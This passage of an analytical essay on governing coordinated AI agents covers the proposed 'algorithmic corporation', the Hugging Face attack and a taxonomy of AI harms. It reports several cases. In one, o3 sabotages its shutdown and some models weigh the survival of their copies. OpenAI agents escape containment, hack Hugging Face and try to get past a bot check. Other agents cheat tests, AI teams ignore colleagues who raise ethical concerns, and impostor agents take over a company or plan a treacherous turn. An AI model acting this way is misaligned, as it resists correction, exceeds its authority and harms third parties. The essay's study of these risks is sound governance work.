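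Giving the power to a regulator would not remove the concern. According to Freedom Bunker, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam complained that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could stop it. An agreement that left a few approved companies and one government office in charge of the most capable systems could come close to the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about.

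Anthropic has been accused of trying to capture its regulator. The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, replies that companies usually do this slowly and behind closed doors, whereas Anthropic is making its case in public. This makes the proposals easier to criticise, but doesn't guarantee that the final rules would be fair to newcomers.

The lack of an agreement could concentrate power too, since an unrestrained race might leave one company far ahead. A speed limit would restrain the leaders most and allow others to catch up. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers used it to catch up. But the cost of audits would burden small companies most. An agreement could therefore strengthen or weaken the leading developers, depending on which effect was larger.

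Competition law is another practical obstacle to coordination. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from working together on safety even when doing so would clearly help. A narrow exemption could let them coordinate safety tests or the timing of training runs while still requiring them to compete on prices.

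The details also determine how much power officials would gain. Amodei suggests that a much stronger new model should wait 60 to 90 days before it can help build its successors. A fixed waiting period for every developer would leave officials little to decide. But he would let an agency extend the period and block the release of models it considered too dangerous. These powers might be necessary in an emergency, but they would let officials hold back one company while its rivals continued.

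## A legal proposal to sort AI agents by shared goals

A court dealing with harm done by AI agents might not know which agents were involved, how many there were or whom they worked for. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), by two law professors and a philosopher, proposes a new kind of company to solve this problem. Under the proposal, the law would sort agents by the goals they share, which is close to a legal version of the coordination bloc.

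### One swarm counted four ways

The paper opens with a story set in 2030. A householder lets Claude, an AI assistant, speed up a slow internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself. Some test the network, and others consult a service that runs on GPT-7, another company's model. Small, cheap Qwen agents examine the router and look for nearby access points, while the household's Alexa coordinates with the rest. Twenty minutes later, Alexa reports that the connection can be improved by 60%.

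Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door. The home network has been using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's, by entering default passwords. The Qwen agents, which no longer exist, had consulted MeshBoost, an AI service that maps networks. An agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the connections, and nobody admits to running it.

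Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the story contains. The answer depends on what one counts.

| Count by | Number in the story | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Three named models, plus whatever MeshBoost runs on | The unexplained Claude falls in with the householder's own |
| Instance | At least 18 Claudes and an unknown number of others | Dozens of suspects, many of which have vanished |
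| Principal | The householder, MeshBoost and perhaps others | No indication of which agent misbehaved |
| Shared goal | One, if all the agents only wanted a faster connection | Nobody can observe the goals directly |

In a more sinister version later in the paper, a stranger tells GPT-7 to build a network of hijacked machines, and GPT-7 starts fifteen Qwen agents, which trick an innocent Claude. GPT-7 and the Qwen agents form a group of sixteen with one goal, and the householder's agents form another group. Sorting the agents by model would separate GPT-7 from the Qwen agents, while sorting them by principal would find the right groups, but only because each group is doing what its principal wants. Sorting by principal would fail if some agents were pursuing a goal that no human had given them, which is the case that worries Arbel and colleagues most.

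Others have also noticed that AI systems are hard to count. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, argue that much of the writing on these systems assumes an answer to the question of identity but has no framework for counting them. Pearson (2026), in *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI*, imagines an assistant called Spot. Its owner copies it for a sister, then moves the original to a newer model, while the sister rewrites the copy's instructions. Both assistants remember the owner, and neither is obviously the real Spot.

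### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which ties an AI's action to a human principal, from thick identity, which picks out a stable unit with coherent goals of its own. That unit may be one instance or a large group.

Thin identity resembles the rules that make banks check who their customers are. Without it, a victim can't sue anyone and a regulator can't tell whether an agent's operator has a licence. Principals often prefer not to be found, and starting another instance is far easier than stealing someone's identity or setting up a shell company. The attack on Hugging Face was an easy case because, as Pearson notes in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, OpenAI would be a clear target if Hugging Face wanted to sue.

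The authors think law also needs thick identity because punishing principals has limits. A principal may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Even a careful principal can't check every decision an agent makes, because delegating would then save no work. They compare the agent to a shop employee who commits a murder. The law may hold the shop liable if it was careless, but it also punishes the employee, who knew about the plan and could have chosen not to carry it out. Similarly, an agent that loses resources whenever it breaks the law has a reason to obey it.

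The proposal assumes that AI agents respond to penalties. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which visitors can change the legal incentives and see how language models adjust. Such a simulation can show that models react to payoffs in a game, but it is weaker evidence about how an agent would respond if it had to learn of a penalty in the middle of a long task and weigh it against finishing.

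A penalty also has to reach the right agent. The paper uses the example of twins, Anna and Betty, and a court that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, the court can't deter her. If instead both twins are happy as long as either succeeds, Anna can give Betty all her money and confess to everything, so punishing Anna alone achieves nothing. The law should treat the first pair as two agents and the second as one, even though each pair has two people.

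Copies of an AI model might resemble either pair. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when the researchers told them that no other copy existed, which suggests that some models take the survival of copies into account. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, partly to reduce resistance to shutdown, but the promise would have little effect on an agent whose goals are limited to a single conversation.

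### How the algorithmic corporation works

The proposed company is called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. It would work as follows.

1. Humans set up the company and disclose that they own it. They normally risk only what they have invested, but courts can make them pay more if they left the company with too little money or used it to hide fraud.
2. The company can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. AI systems run it, and they have no legal identity outside it.
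3. An AI manager receives a private digital key. Any act signed with the key is the company's act, and the company can't plead that a rogue agent exceeded its authority.
4. The manager issues limited certificates, called tokens, to other agents. One Claude may inspect the network settings, another may spend up to $100, and GPT-7 may only read. Banks and shops check these permissions against a public register in a fraction of a second.
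5. The company holds the money and computing power that its agents need, so a court can take them away.
6. The manager therefore has a reason to share broad control only with agents that have the same goals.
7. Companies whose managers choose badly run out of money and disappear.

Most of this is ordinary company law and software. Websites already prove their identity with similar certificates. In the story, investigators could trace the token behind the disputed connection to a company and its owner, even if the agent that used it no longer existed.

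The argument for thick identity depends on predictions about whom managers will trust and which companies will survive. Trust and survival are supposed to sort agents by goal without any official having to know the goals, or even how many agents a company contains. The authors' slogan is that A-corps are "markets for personal identity".

### Does scarcity produce coherent groups?

The prediction about managers rests on what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis. Whatever its goal, an agent needs resources, above all computing power, without which it can't run. If a manager gives the key to an agent with other goals, that agent may spend everything on those goals.

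In the proposal's example, one Claude is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another a flight to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul Claude holds the key, it could let the other research taxis to the airport and give it more permissions as trust grows. Even an exact copy might be a rival if an agent wants to be the one that helps the user, rather than just wanting the user to be helped.

This plausibly explains why the agents at the top would share a goal, but not why the whole company would. Arbel and colleagues also expect managers to hire agents with different goals, give them narrow permissions, and pay them by letting them use some of the company's resources. An A-corp could then consist of three managers who share a goal and five hundred hired agents who don't. Treating them all as one actor may be sensible when a court awards damages, as it is with human firms, but it sorts most of the agents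 by who controls them rather than by shared goals.

Scarcity also affects only agents that care about the future, and some agents, like those on the wiki, run only briefly. An agent that stops running once it has booked a flight loses nothing if the company goes bankrupt the next day.

Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner might take all the assets as dividends and close the company, though they think a sensible owner might pay a successful AI a kind of salary. Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, would rely more on owners, who would contract for duties of loyalty, monitor their AI managers and keep the power to remove them. This would give a manager another reason to behave, but it would depend on the owner's supervision, and thick identity was wanted because owners have limited ability to supervise.

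The threat of seizure also depends on how much there is to seize. Suppose breaking the law brings an agent a benefit worth $B$, which it keeps even if caught, and a court catches it with probability $q$ and takes the company's assets, worth $A$. The threat deters the agent only if

$$qA > B.$$

If the benefit is worth $2,000 and the chance of being caught is 10%, the company needs more than $20,000 in assets for the risk of losing them to deter it. A company with $500 has too little to lose. A minimum capital requirement would help, and so would the record that the tokens leave, since it should raise the chance of being caught.

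Selection is meant to correct managers' mistakes, but it may not keep up with new ones. Suppose 5% of coherent companies and 20% of incoherent ones fail each month. If equal numbers of each start out and no more are founded, 89% of the survivors after a year are coherent. If new companies are founded at a steady rate and half are coherent, the coherent share settles at 80%. If nine in ten new companies are incoherent, it settles at only 31%. Software can found companies very quickly, so the proportion of new companies that are coherent may matter more than failure rates. Selection also favours whatever keeps a company solvent, including undetected crimes.

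Arbel and colleagues support both mechanisms by analogy with human firms and do not test either. *The Static Agent Assumption*, a critique of the A-corp, accepts their diagnosis but argues that the proposal wrongly treats AI agents as persistent entities with a stable level of intentionality. Arbel and colleagues have a partial answer, because a company can outlast all its members, as ordinary corporations do. This deals with agents that come and go, but not with a manager whose own goals change, which could turn the company into a different actor under the same registration number. Some agents in the DeepMind experiment quickly changed sides, which suggests that this is a real possibility.

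### Impostors and outsiders

An agent that wants the key has a good reason to pretend to share the manager's goals. Arbel and colleagues expect managers to give agents small permissions at first and to run tests and audits, but still to make mistakes. They describe two agents with full control and different goals racing to spend the company's money until the company collapses.

A more skilful impostor could revoke the other agents' permissions and run the company efficiently for its own purposes. The company would then have coherent goals, and selection would have no basis for removing it. The law could still punish the company's crimes, so thick identity would survive in a sense, but the goals would be the impostor's. At best, the mechanism produces unity, without ensuring that the united company is safe or serves its owner.

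A single group could also hide behind several companies, with one holding the money while another takes the risks, like the twins who are happy if either succeeds. Arbel and colleagues reply that registering and funding extra companies is costly, and that courts can already reverse some transfers meant to cheat creditors. The single-entity doctrine in competition law allows separately registered companies to be treated as one, but it relies on common ownership and control, and AI managers with the same goals might work for unrelated owners.

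Other agents might never join an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues expect sellers of computing power to prefer customers they can sue, but accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough. Some people harmed by AI, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, never chose to deal with it. A deceptive agent may forge its credentials, a buyer of illegal goods wants no records, and an ordinary seller may find it cheaper not to check credentials. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents that take significant actions to carry credentials and businesses to check them, perhaps starting with finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

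Agents could still get around such a law. The proposal adds no checks for humans acting for themselves, so an agent could pose as a human. Agents can also take resources instead of buying them. The authors say a stolen copy of a model's weights is harmless, like DNA in a test tube, until somebody supplies the computing power to run it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without buying anything, and a swarm that hijacked other people's computers, as Amodei fears one might, would escape the resource constraint. A small, neglected wiki would also be unlikely to check anyone's certificate.

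### The authors' replies to three objections

One objection is that penalties work on people because people feel fear and pain. The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a related point in a dispute with Argentina's president, asking what one could do to an AI that has neither money to lose nor a body to imprison. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) likewise describes AI personhood as possible but problematic, because legal responsibility requires meaningful consequences for a breach. Arbel and colleagues reply that their argument requires no assumptions about feelings. An A-corp gives the agents money to lose, and agents that act to achieve goals will act to avoid losing it. This answers Harari's point about money if the agents behave this way outside a simulation.

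Another objection is that an A-corp could help an AI gather strength for a "treacherous turn", in which it behaves well until it is strong enough to rebel. The authors answer that courts could see and seize the A-corp's resources, and that a lawful way to pursue its goals would make rebellion less attractive to the AI. The second point builds on earlier work by Salib and Goldstein (2026), who model humans and AIs as players in a prisoner's dilemma where, under present law, each side does best by permanently disempowering the other. They argue that giving AIs rights to hold property and make contracts could reduce the danger. But a lawful income deters a takeover only while it is worth more than the AI's likely gains from one, and those gains may grow as the AI becomes more powerful.

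Arbel and colleagues add that other A-corps would profit from a stable legal order and could join forces against a rogue. But those A-corps could instead back the likely winner, as the officers in Singh's study of coups did. Arbel and colleagues do not claim that A-corps can solve the problem alone.

They answer the fear of an AI oligarchy by asking, "Compared to what?" Without A-corps, the profits from automation might go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps, ban them from critical sectors, or let them grow only if they had a good record. These remedies are reasonable as long as voters and officials keep real power over very rich companies. A company without human staff would also lack a safeguard that matters in a coup, because it would have no employees who could refuse an illegal order.

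### Argentina's version

Argentina may be the first country to try something similar. On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to create "automated companies". *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) describes these as run entirely by AI agents, but the bill requires a human administrator to oversee operations, according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it also requires a human promoter with unlimited liability.

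Milei says that legal personhood would make AI-run companies easier to regulate, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*. Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores* reports that critics have warned of "artificial impunity". Arbel and colleagues like the rule that a company must pay for harm done by its AI agents, but point out that the bill provides no keys, no register of agents' credentials and no disclosure of the ultimate owners. As a result, a victim may be entitled to compensation but unable to find out whose agents did the damage.

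By contrast, Idaho, Utah and Tennessee have barred AI systems from being legal persons, according to Pearson. An A-corp might still be lawful there, because the company would be the legal person and humans would own it. Tennessee already recognises organisations that software partly governs.

### Does the scheme strengthen the groups it reveals?

The A-corp would make groups of agents visible by rewarding agents for forming groups. It gives managers an incentive to find agents with compatible goals, provides them with a record of what each agent has done, and lets them cut off any agent that breaks a rule. The whistleblowers in the DeepMind experiment lacked this power to enforce rules. Contracts would also help separate A-corps make promises to each other. The scheme would therefore raise coordination capacity within and between companies.

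Arbel and colleagues would answer that agents are entering the economy anyway, and that the only choice is whether they do so anonymously or with names and assets that the law can reach. How convincing this is depends on what the agents would have done without an A-corp. The July agents formed a large group with no legal help, so an A-corp might add little to the capacity of agents like these while making them much more visible. But an A-corp might have united some of the DeepMind agents around the cheating and silenced those that objected.

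The money that makes a company dangerous also gives the law leverage over it. By the inequality above, a company with $500 is hard to deter, but it can't do much. A company with $500 million can buy computing power for an enormous number of agents, and it has a lot to lose.

The register, keys and tokens provide most of the proposal's visibility, while letting AI systems control assets creates the incentive to unite. A government could adopt the first part without the second, so that agents carry credentials that lead to a human owner and the owner keeps the money. Arbel and colleagues would object that this provides only thin identity and leaves no way to penalise an agent directly. But it seems the safer place to start, because nobody has tested whether such penalties work.

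If governments later let AI systems control assets, they could begin with a low limit and raise it for companies with good records. The limit would have to apply jointly to companies whose managers shared a goal, because otherwise a group could double its allowance by registering a second company.

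## What classifying by group does to misuse, accident and structural harm

The A-corp would group agents by shared goals so that a court has someone to penalise. Most people who classify AI risks still sort them into misuse, accidents and structural harm, so a classification by group would have to replace these categories or work alongside them. The table below applies both classifications to the cases with a recognisable harm. The labels in its last column are judgements, and some are open to dispute.

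| Case | Headcount | Coordination blocs | Whose goal it served | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda swarm (hypothetical) | One operator, thousands of AI personas | One | The operator's | Misuse |
| AI-enabled coup (hypothetical) | A few plotters, many AI systems | One, facing people who may fail to unite | The plotters' | Misuse |
| RealPage, if the allegations are true | One software company, about 50 large landlords | One, for setting rents | The landlords' and RealPage's | Misuse |
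| AI consultancy in an experiment | 3 to 16 agents | One | The client's | Accident |
| Attack on Hugging Face | About 700 agents | One | The agents', who wanted to pass a test | Accident |
| Answers on the wiki | Unknown, with 1,201 names on test pages | One loose bloc at most | The agents', who wanted to pass a test | Accident |
| Cheating in the DeepMind experiment | 100 agents, of which 14 cheated | None that lasted | Each cheat's own | Accident |
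| Two pricing agents in a laboratory | Two agents for two firms | Two, or one if agreement isn't required | Both firms' | Structural |
| Developers who race | A few companies | Several | Each company's own | Structural |
| Flash crash of 2010 | Trading algorithms from many firms | Many | Each firm's own, until prices collapsed | Structural |

Headcount is a poor guide to whether a harm is classed as misuse, accident or structural, since two agents can produce a structural harm and 700 can produce an accident. Headcount can also depend on which activity is counted, since far more agents used the message board in July than took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

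The other columns match best at the top and bottom of the table. When one person directs a whole group towards a harmful end, the group is one bloc serving that person's goal, and the harm is misuse. When groups with separate goals interfere with each other, there are several blocs and the harm is structural.

One bloc can be behind either misuse or an accident, so counting blocs doesn't distinguish the two. The goal column usually does, but the AI consultancy is an exception. It served its client's goal of growing the business, although the client had not asked for anything unethical. Serving someone's goal can therefore cause harm that person didn't want.

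### A propagandist's swarm and the Hugging Face swarm

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying what they write, adapt in real time to people and platforms, need very little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

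Despite the name, none of these features requires a malicious human. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came close to having all five. They divided up the work without human supervision and also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal Labs. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, they tried to use another AI model to get past a website's test for keeping out bots. They also had identities of a sort. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, reports that any agent could at first post under any name, that some impersonated others, and that some then began signing their messages cryptographically. The definition therefore identifies a type of bloc, and someone still has to find out whether anyone meant it to do harm.

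A propagandist who ran such a swarm would mean harm. One person could operate thousands of personas that seem to be unconnected citizens who agree. Readers who are influenced by what others think would then overestimate how popular an opinion is. If every persona takes the operator's side, their opinions have a correlation of 1, so the effective number of independent opinions is one, however many accounts there are. This is the best case for classifying by group, because the harm comes from people counting each persona separately when they should count them all as one bloc.

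The threat is still partly a forecast. The Russian Internet Research Agency relied on human staff for its 2016 campaign on Twitter. 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and the campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI to remove many of the limits on such campaigns, but they say the resulting harms depend on how platforms and governments respond.

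Schroeder and colleagues aim their remedies at platforms and, through them, at the operator. Platforms would continuously monitor traffic for coordination unlikely to be a coincidence, and outsiders would audit the results. Users could choose to hide posts that probably came from a swarm. Platforms that refused to comply could lose access to advertising markets or app stores. The researchers prefer to check whether accounts are authentic and independent rather than whether their posts are true, so platforms don't have to judge the truth of every post. But real grassroots movements also post in sudden bursts, and an operator can train a swarm to imitate them.

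These remedies would have done little about the attack on Hugging Face, because no propagandist was behind it and OpenAI did not intend to attack another company. OpenAI had to isolate its agents better, monitor them and change how it trained them. Classifying by group would label both swarms "one bloc of many agents", and a regulator who knew only that would not know whether to look for someone misusing the agents or for a flaw in how they were trained or contained.

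The remedies may even work against each other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An agent that follows instructions more faithfully is less likely to join an unauthorised attack, but more useful to a propagandist. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss much more capable future systems, and they think alignment without this drawback is possible in principle. Their argument is still a good reason to classify misuse and accidents separately, because a developer who treats all swarms alike could make one problem worse while solving the other.

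The boundary between misuse and accident can blur within a single swarm. Schroeder and colleagues describe agents that adapt locally and only occasionally synchronise with a central node, and warn that such a group might develop its own norms and abandon its original constraints. Suppose an operator tells a swarm to discredit a politician, and after a few weeks it starts threatening her children, which the operator never wanted. The smear campaign is misuse and the threats are partly an accident, although the same bloc does both. The operator could reasonably be held responsible for both because they released a swarm that nobody was supervising.

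### Accidents without a faulty part

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a team of AI agents can cause harm when it is hard to say which member was at fault. This differs from the usual idea of an accident, in which a component fails. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of agents running on the same model. Most of them work at Anthropic, and they mainly tested its Claude models.

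In ten of the twelve tasks, the team was a consultancy whose managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and wrote a business proposal for a client. The researchers based each task on a large enforcement action by a different US federal agency. For example, one client was a regional bank that wanted a larger market share and higher profits. Countrywide Financial had pursued the same aims through discriminatory lending, which cost it $355 million. The single agent also received the list of roles and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing its proposal.

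The other two tasks involved software. In each, a project manager split the job among several programmers, who approved one another's work. One team built a news recommender from data in which false articles tended to attract more views. The other wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

An AI grader scored the consultancy's proposals from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics score measured how well they followed principles adapted from the document that Anthropic trains Claude on. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams produced proposals that were better for business but much less ethical. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, almost half the scale. Part of the gap came from single agents refusing more tasks, since a refusal received a perfect ethics score, but the gap was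 still 2.27 points without refusals. On a task about selling painkillers, single agents averaged 5.16 and teams 3.42.

An AI grader might simply reward cautious wording, so people also rated 74 proposals by what would happen if a client carried them out. The human raters, who were crowdworkers rather than ethicists, gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the AI grader's 0.85 and 0.42. The gap between single agents and teams is smaller in the human ratings but still large.

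The transcripts suggest that dividing the work was a large part of the problem. Agents that only had to search the web or project the finances usually did their jobs without considering ethics. Agents with broader roles often raised concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, a programmer devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had built a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy anyway.

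If each agent counts separately, this harm looks structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. Making one agent more scrupulous might achieve nothing, because the others could stop emailing it. If the whole team counts as one actor, the harm is an accident, and the team's operator could prevent it by dividing the work differently. Classifying by group is better here because it directs attention to the operator, who can redesign the team.

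Shen and colleagues also varied the consultancy across 90 organisations of 3 to 16 agents. Neither size nor structure had much effect on the gap. This is further evidence against relying on headcount, though all of these organisations were small.

### Was the model at fault after all?

The researchers repeated the main experiments with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know whether it behaved better in general or specifically in teams, and used the formula

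$$\text{score} = c + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 N + \beta_3 TN.$$

Here $c$ is the baseline, $T$ is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and $N$ is 1 for the newer model and 0 for the older one. The effect of working in a team is $\beta_1$ with the older model and $\beta_1+\beta_3$ with the newer one. If the newer model were more ethical by the same amount alone and in a team, $\beta_3$ would be zero. The ethics scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows.

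| Task | Effect of working in a team, Opus 4.1 | Effect of working in a team, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |

The gap almost disappeared on two types of task and stayed the same on the third. In the consultancy, a single Opus 4.5 agent scored 0.066 higher than a single Opus 4.1 agent, which was not a statistically significant difference. An Opus 4.5 team scored 0.504 higher than an Opus 4.1 team. A developer who tested only single agents would have considered the two models about equally ethical and missed nearly all of the improvement in teams.

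So the fault may have been in the parts, but appeared only when they worked together. Replacing the model would fix two of the three problems, but the news recommender would still need a different remedy. Results from the other models make it hard to generalise. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similarly large gap, but the two GPT models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5 mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. All five models date from 2025, so teams of current models may behave differently.

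The classification also depends on what the operator knows. *TASRA* separates harm that turns out worse than the creators expected from "willful indifference", where they foresee harm but proceed for profit or influence. If a company uses such a team without knowing about these results, any harm it causes is an accident. If it has read them and still doesn't test its team, the harm is closer to indifference, even though the team is the same.

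### What "accident" leaves out

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides what others call accidents into two categories. In misalignment, an AI system does something it knows its developer did not intend. In a mistake, it causes harm without realising. The attack on Hugging Face seems to be misalignment, while one of the consultancy's agents that searches the web for a harmful plan without considering where it leads is probably making a mistake. Both can happen in one bloc, so counting blocs also loses this distinction.

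Simon instead asks separately whether a group coordinates well, whether its beliefs are accurate, and whether it stays within what it is authorised to do. The July agents coordinated well enough to attack a company, but many were wrong about how OpenAI would judge their work, and the attack was unauthorised. A propagandist's swarm might coordinate equally well, have accurate beliefs and do exactly what its principal authorised. The idea of a bloc covers only coordination. Simon worked only from published accounts, so his study shares their limitations.

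"Accident" can also suggest that nobody is to blame. The AI Incident Database lists a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives ignored two employees who warned them about security months before the attack. If the report is right, negligence may have contributed. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* places negligence between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, comments that the crashes of Boeing's 737 Max were accidents, but that people still blame Boeing for them. His usage seems better for a taxonomy because it lets a regulator record that nobody intended the harm without excusing whoever could have prevented it.

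### Several blocs, several kinds of trouble

A simple count of blocs is least useful for classifying structural harm. The DeepMind framework defines this as harm that would still have happened if one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls had been different. Such harms nearly always involve several blocs, so the count would put almost all of them in the same category without identifying their cause.

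*TASRA* has a similar difficulty, because its category for diffusion of responsibility covers harms with very different causes. Critch and Russell illustrate the category with the flash crash and two fictional stories.

In one story, employers use a public algorithm to predict which job applicants are likely to be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some start to steal. The police use the same algorithm to choose suspects, so they arrest more people of this kind, and those arrests reinforce the algorithm's predictions. The employers and the police make the same error with the same tool without coordinating, and each side's decisions make the other's look more accurate.

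In the other story, companies hand management to software. Those that keep human managers fall behind, and the automated companies increasingly trade with one another until they can operate without people. They then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. The story combines a race, in which no company can slow down alone without falling behind, with a market failure, in which companies don't pay for the damage they cause.

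These problems need different remedies. Developers in a race need an agreement they can enforce. Pollution by companies needs a tax or a rule, and a private agreement among the companies could make matters worse if they used it to resist regulation. Organisations that make parallel errors need to depend less on the same tool.

The importance of the last remedy is easy to calculate. Suppose five hospitals each use an AI model to assess emergency patients, and each model has a 2% chance of failing badly in a given week. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same week is

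$$0.02^5 = 0.0000000032,$$

or about three in a billion. If all five use one model that fails everywhere at once, it is 2%. There are five blocs in both cases, and the hospitals don't have to communicate for the danger to arise.

Hammond and colleagues' categories of miscoordination, conflict and collusion would separate the race from the pricing agents, but they don't fit the hospitals, which weren't trying to cooperate. A taxonomy of blocs would therefore have to record whether a bloc's members are connected by a contest, a cost they impose on others, or a shared source of error.

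### How the OECD's monitor labelled the swarms

The existing labels were already hard to apply in 2026. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies news reports about AI incidents. Policymakers and researchers use it widely, according to *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026). An AI system writes the monitor's summaries and explanations, which the OECD marks as AI-generated and not its official view. They show how that system applied the usual vocabulary to the news, not what the OECD's experts think.

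The monitor produced at least eight entries on the Hugging Face attack between 21 July and 23 August, some of which also covered other events. Their descriptions of who did it, and what went wrong, varied:

- On 21 July, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) attributed the attack to several AI models and a "malfunction".
- On 25 July, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* mentioned one agent and gave the cause as "malfunction and unauthorized use".
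- On 28 July, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* counted two models and chose "malfunction or misuse".
- On the same day, *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* returned to a single agent, with "malfunction and misuse".
- On 6 August, *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* described a group that had coordinated for months, with "malfunction and use".

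Some of this variation has causes other than taxonomy. In July, journalists were still writing about a single rogue agent, and the investigators did not publish their count of about 1,200 agents on the message board until late August. The classifier may also have used "misuse" loosely, to mean that the agents misused other people's computers. But the label would still lead an investigator to look for a person with bad intentions.

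The OECD's entries on the wiki incident were no better. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* combined it with the Hugging Face attack under "malfunction and misuse". Another, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection*, classified it as "use and malfunction" and dated its start to May 2023, three years too early.

People counted the attack more consistently than the automated monitor did. The human-edited AI Incident Database treats the Hugging Face attack as one incident with twelve reports, and the software developer Simon Willison called it an "accidental cyber-attack". The monitor had trouble counting incidents, much as others have had trouble counting agents. Anyone who used its entries to measure how often AI agents attack companies could count this attack several times. Another entry, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack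 Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*, has the opposite fault of combining models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in one incident.

Researchers have also disagreed about how to label risks from multiple agents. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from earlier taxonomies, codes each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it and whether the cause is intentional. For disinformation, surveillance and influence, 68% of entries fall under intentional human action. For multi-agent risks, the most common combination of cause and intent covers only 32% of entries, and the rest are spread over seven others. These risks may be more varied, but it is also hard to assign an intention to a group when the categories are built for a single human or machine.

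### Three possible designs

A taxonomy could take coordination blocs into account in at least three ways. It could drop individual entities and classify only blocs. It could keep the categories of misuse, accident and structural harm and add the degree of coordination as a separate axis. Or it could use blocs as its units and record each bloc's principal. A good design should work before any harm occurs, point to a remedy, and stay useful when groups split.

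| Design | Can one apply it beforehand? | Does it point to a remedy? | Does it survive a split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocs only | Partly, from channels and permissions | Partly, by showing which links to cut | No |
| Three categories plus degree of coordination | Yes for imagined scenarios, partly for real systems | Usually, but not if groups oppose each other | The category usually does, the degree may not |
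| Blocs with their principals | Mostly, if operators register their agents | Yes for one bloc, but several need more detail | The principals do, the blocs may not |

The blocs-only design is the simplest and the closest to the original argument. Its labels depend on whether a group acts as one, which is hard to know in advance. Jørgensen and colleagues offer a formal test, but it requires intervening on the group and observing the response. This is practical in a simulation but rarely possible before a company deploys its agents. A regulator could use the design to identify the channel between agents as the place to look, but not to decide whether to prosecute a propagandist or repair a test.

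Classifying by group works worst when groups split. A record of the DeepMind agents as one bloc would have been out of date within an hour. Simon notes that the groups in OpenAI's two incidents dissolved when their runs ended, and argues that they are better described as a range of individual responses than as a single actor. If a taxonomy records only blocs, an investigator who arrives a day later may find nothing to classify.

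A classifier can assign each case to one of the three categories and separately rate its degree of coordination. The attack on Hugging Face is then an accident with high coordination, and a self-driving car that misreads a road is an accident with none. A propaganda swarm is misuse with high coordination. A race between developers is a case of structural harm with low coordination, and the pricing agents are a case with more.

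*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* already treats intent and the number of agents as separate dimensions and lists remedies for each. For intentional harm, it lists checks on customers and the disruption of malicious use. For unintentional harm, it lists accountability and an analysis of what failed, and for multi-agent risks, a map of how agents interact. A regulator could therefore check the customers behind a propaganda swarm, analyse what failed in the Hugging Face attack, and map the interactions in both. It would be a modest change for the scheme to record the degree of coordination instead of whether there is one agent or several.

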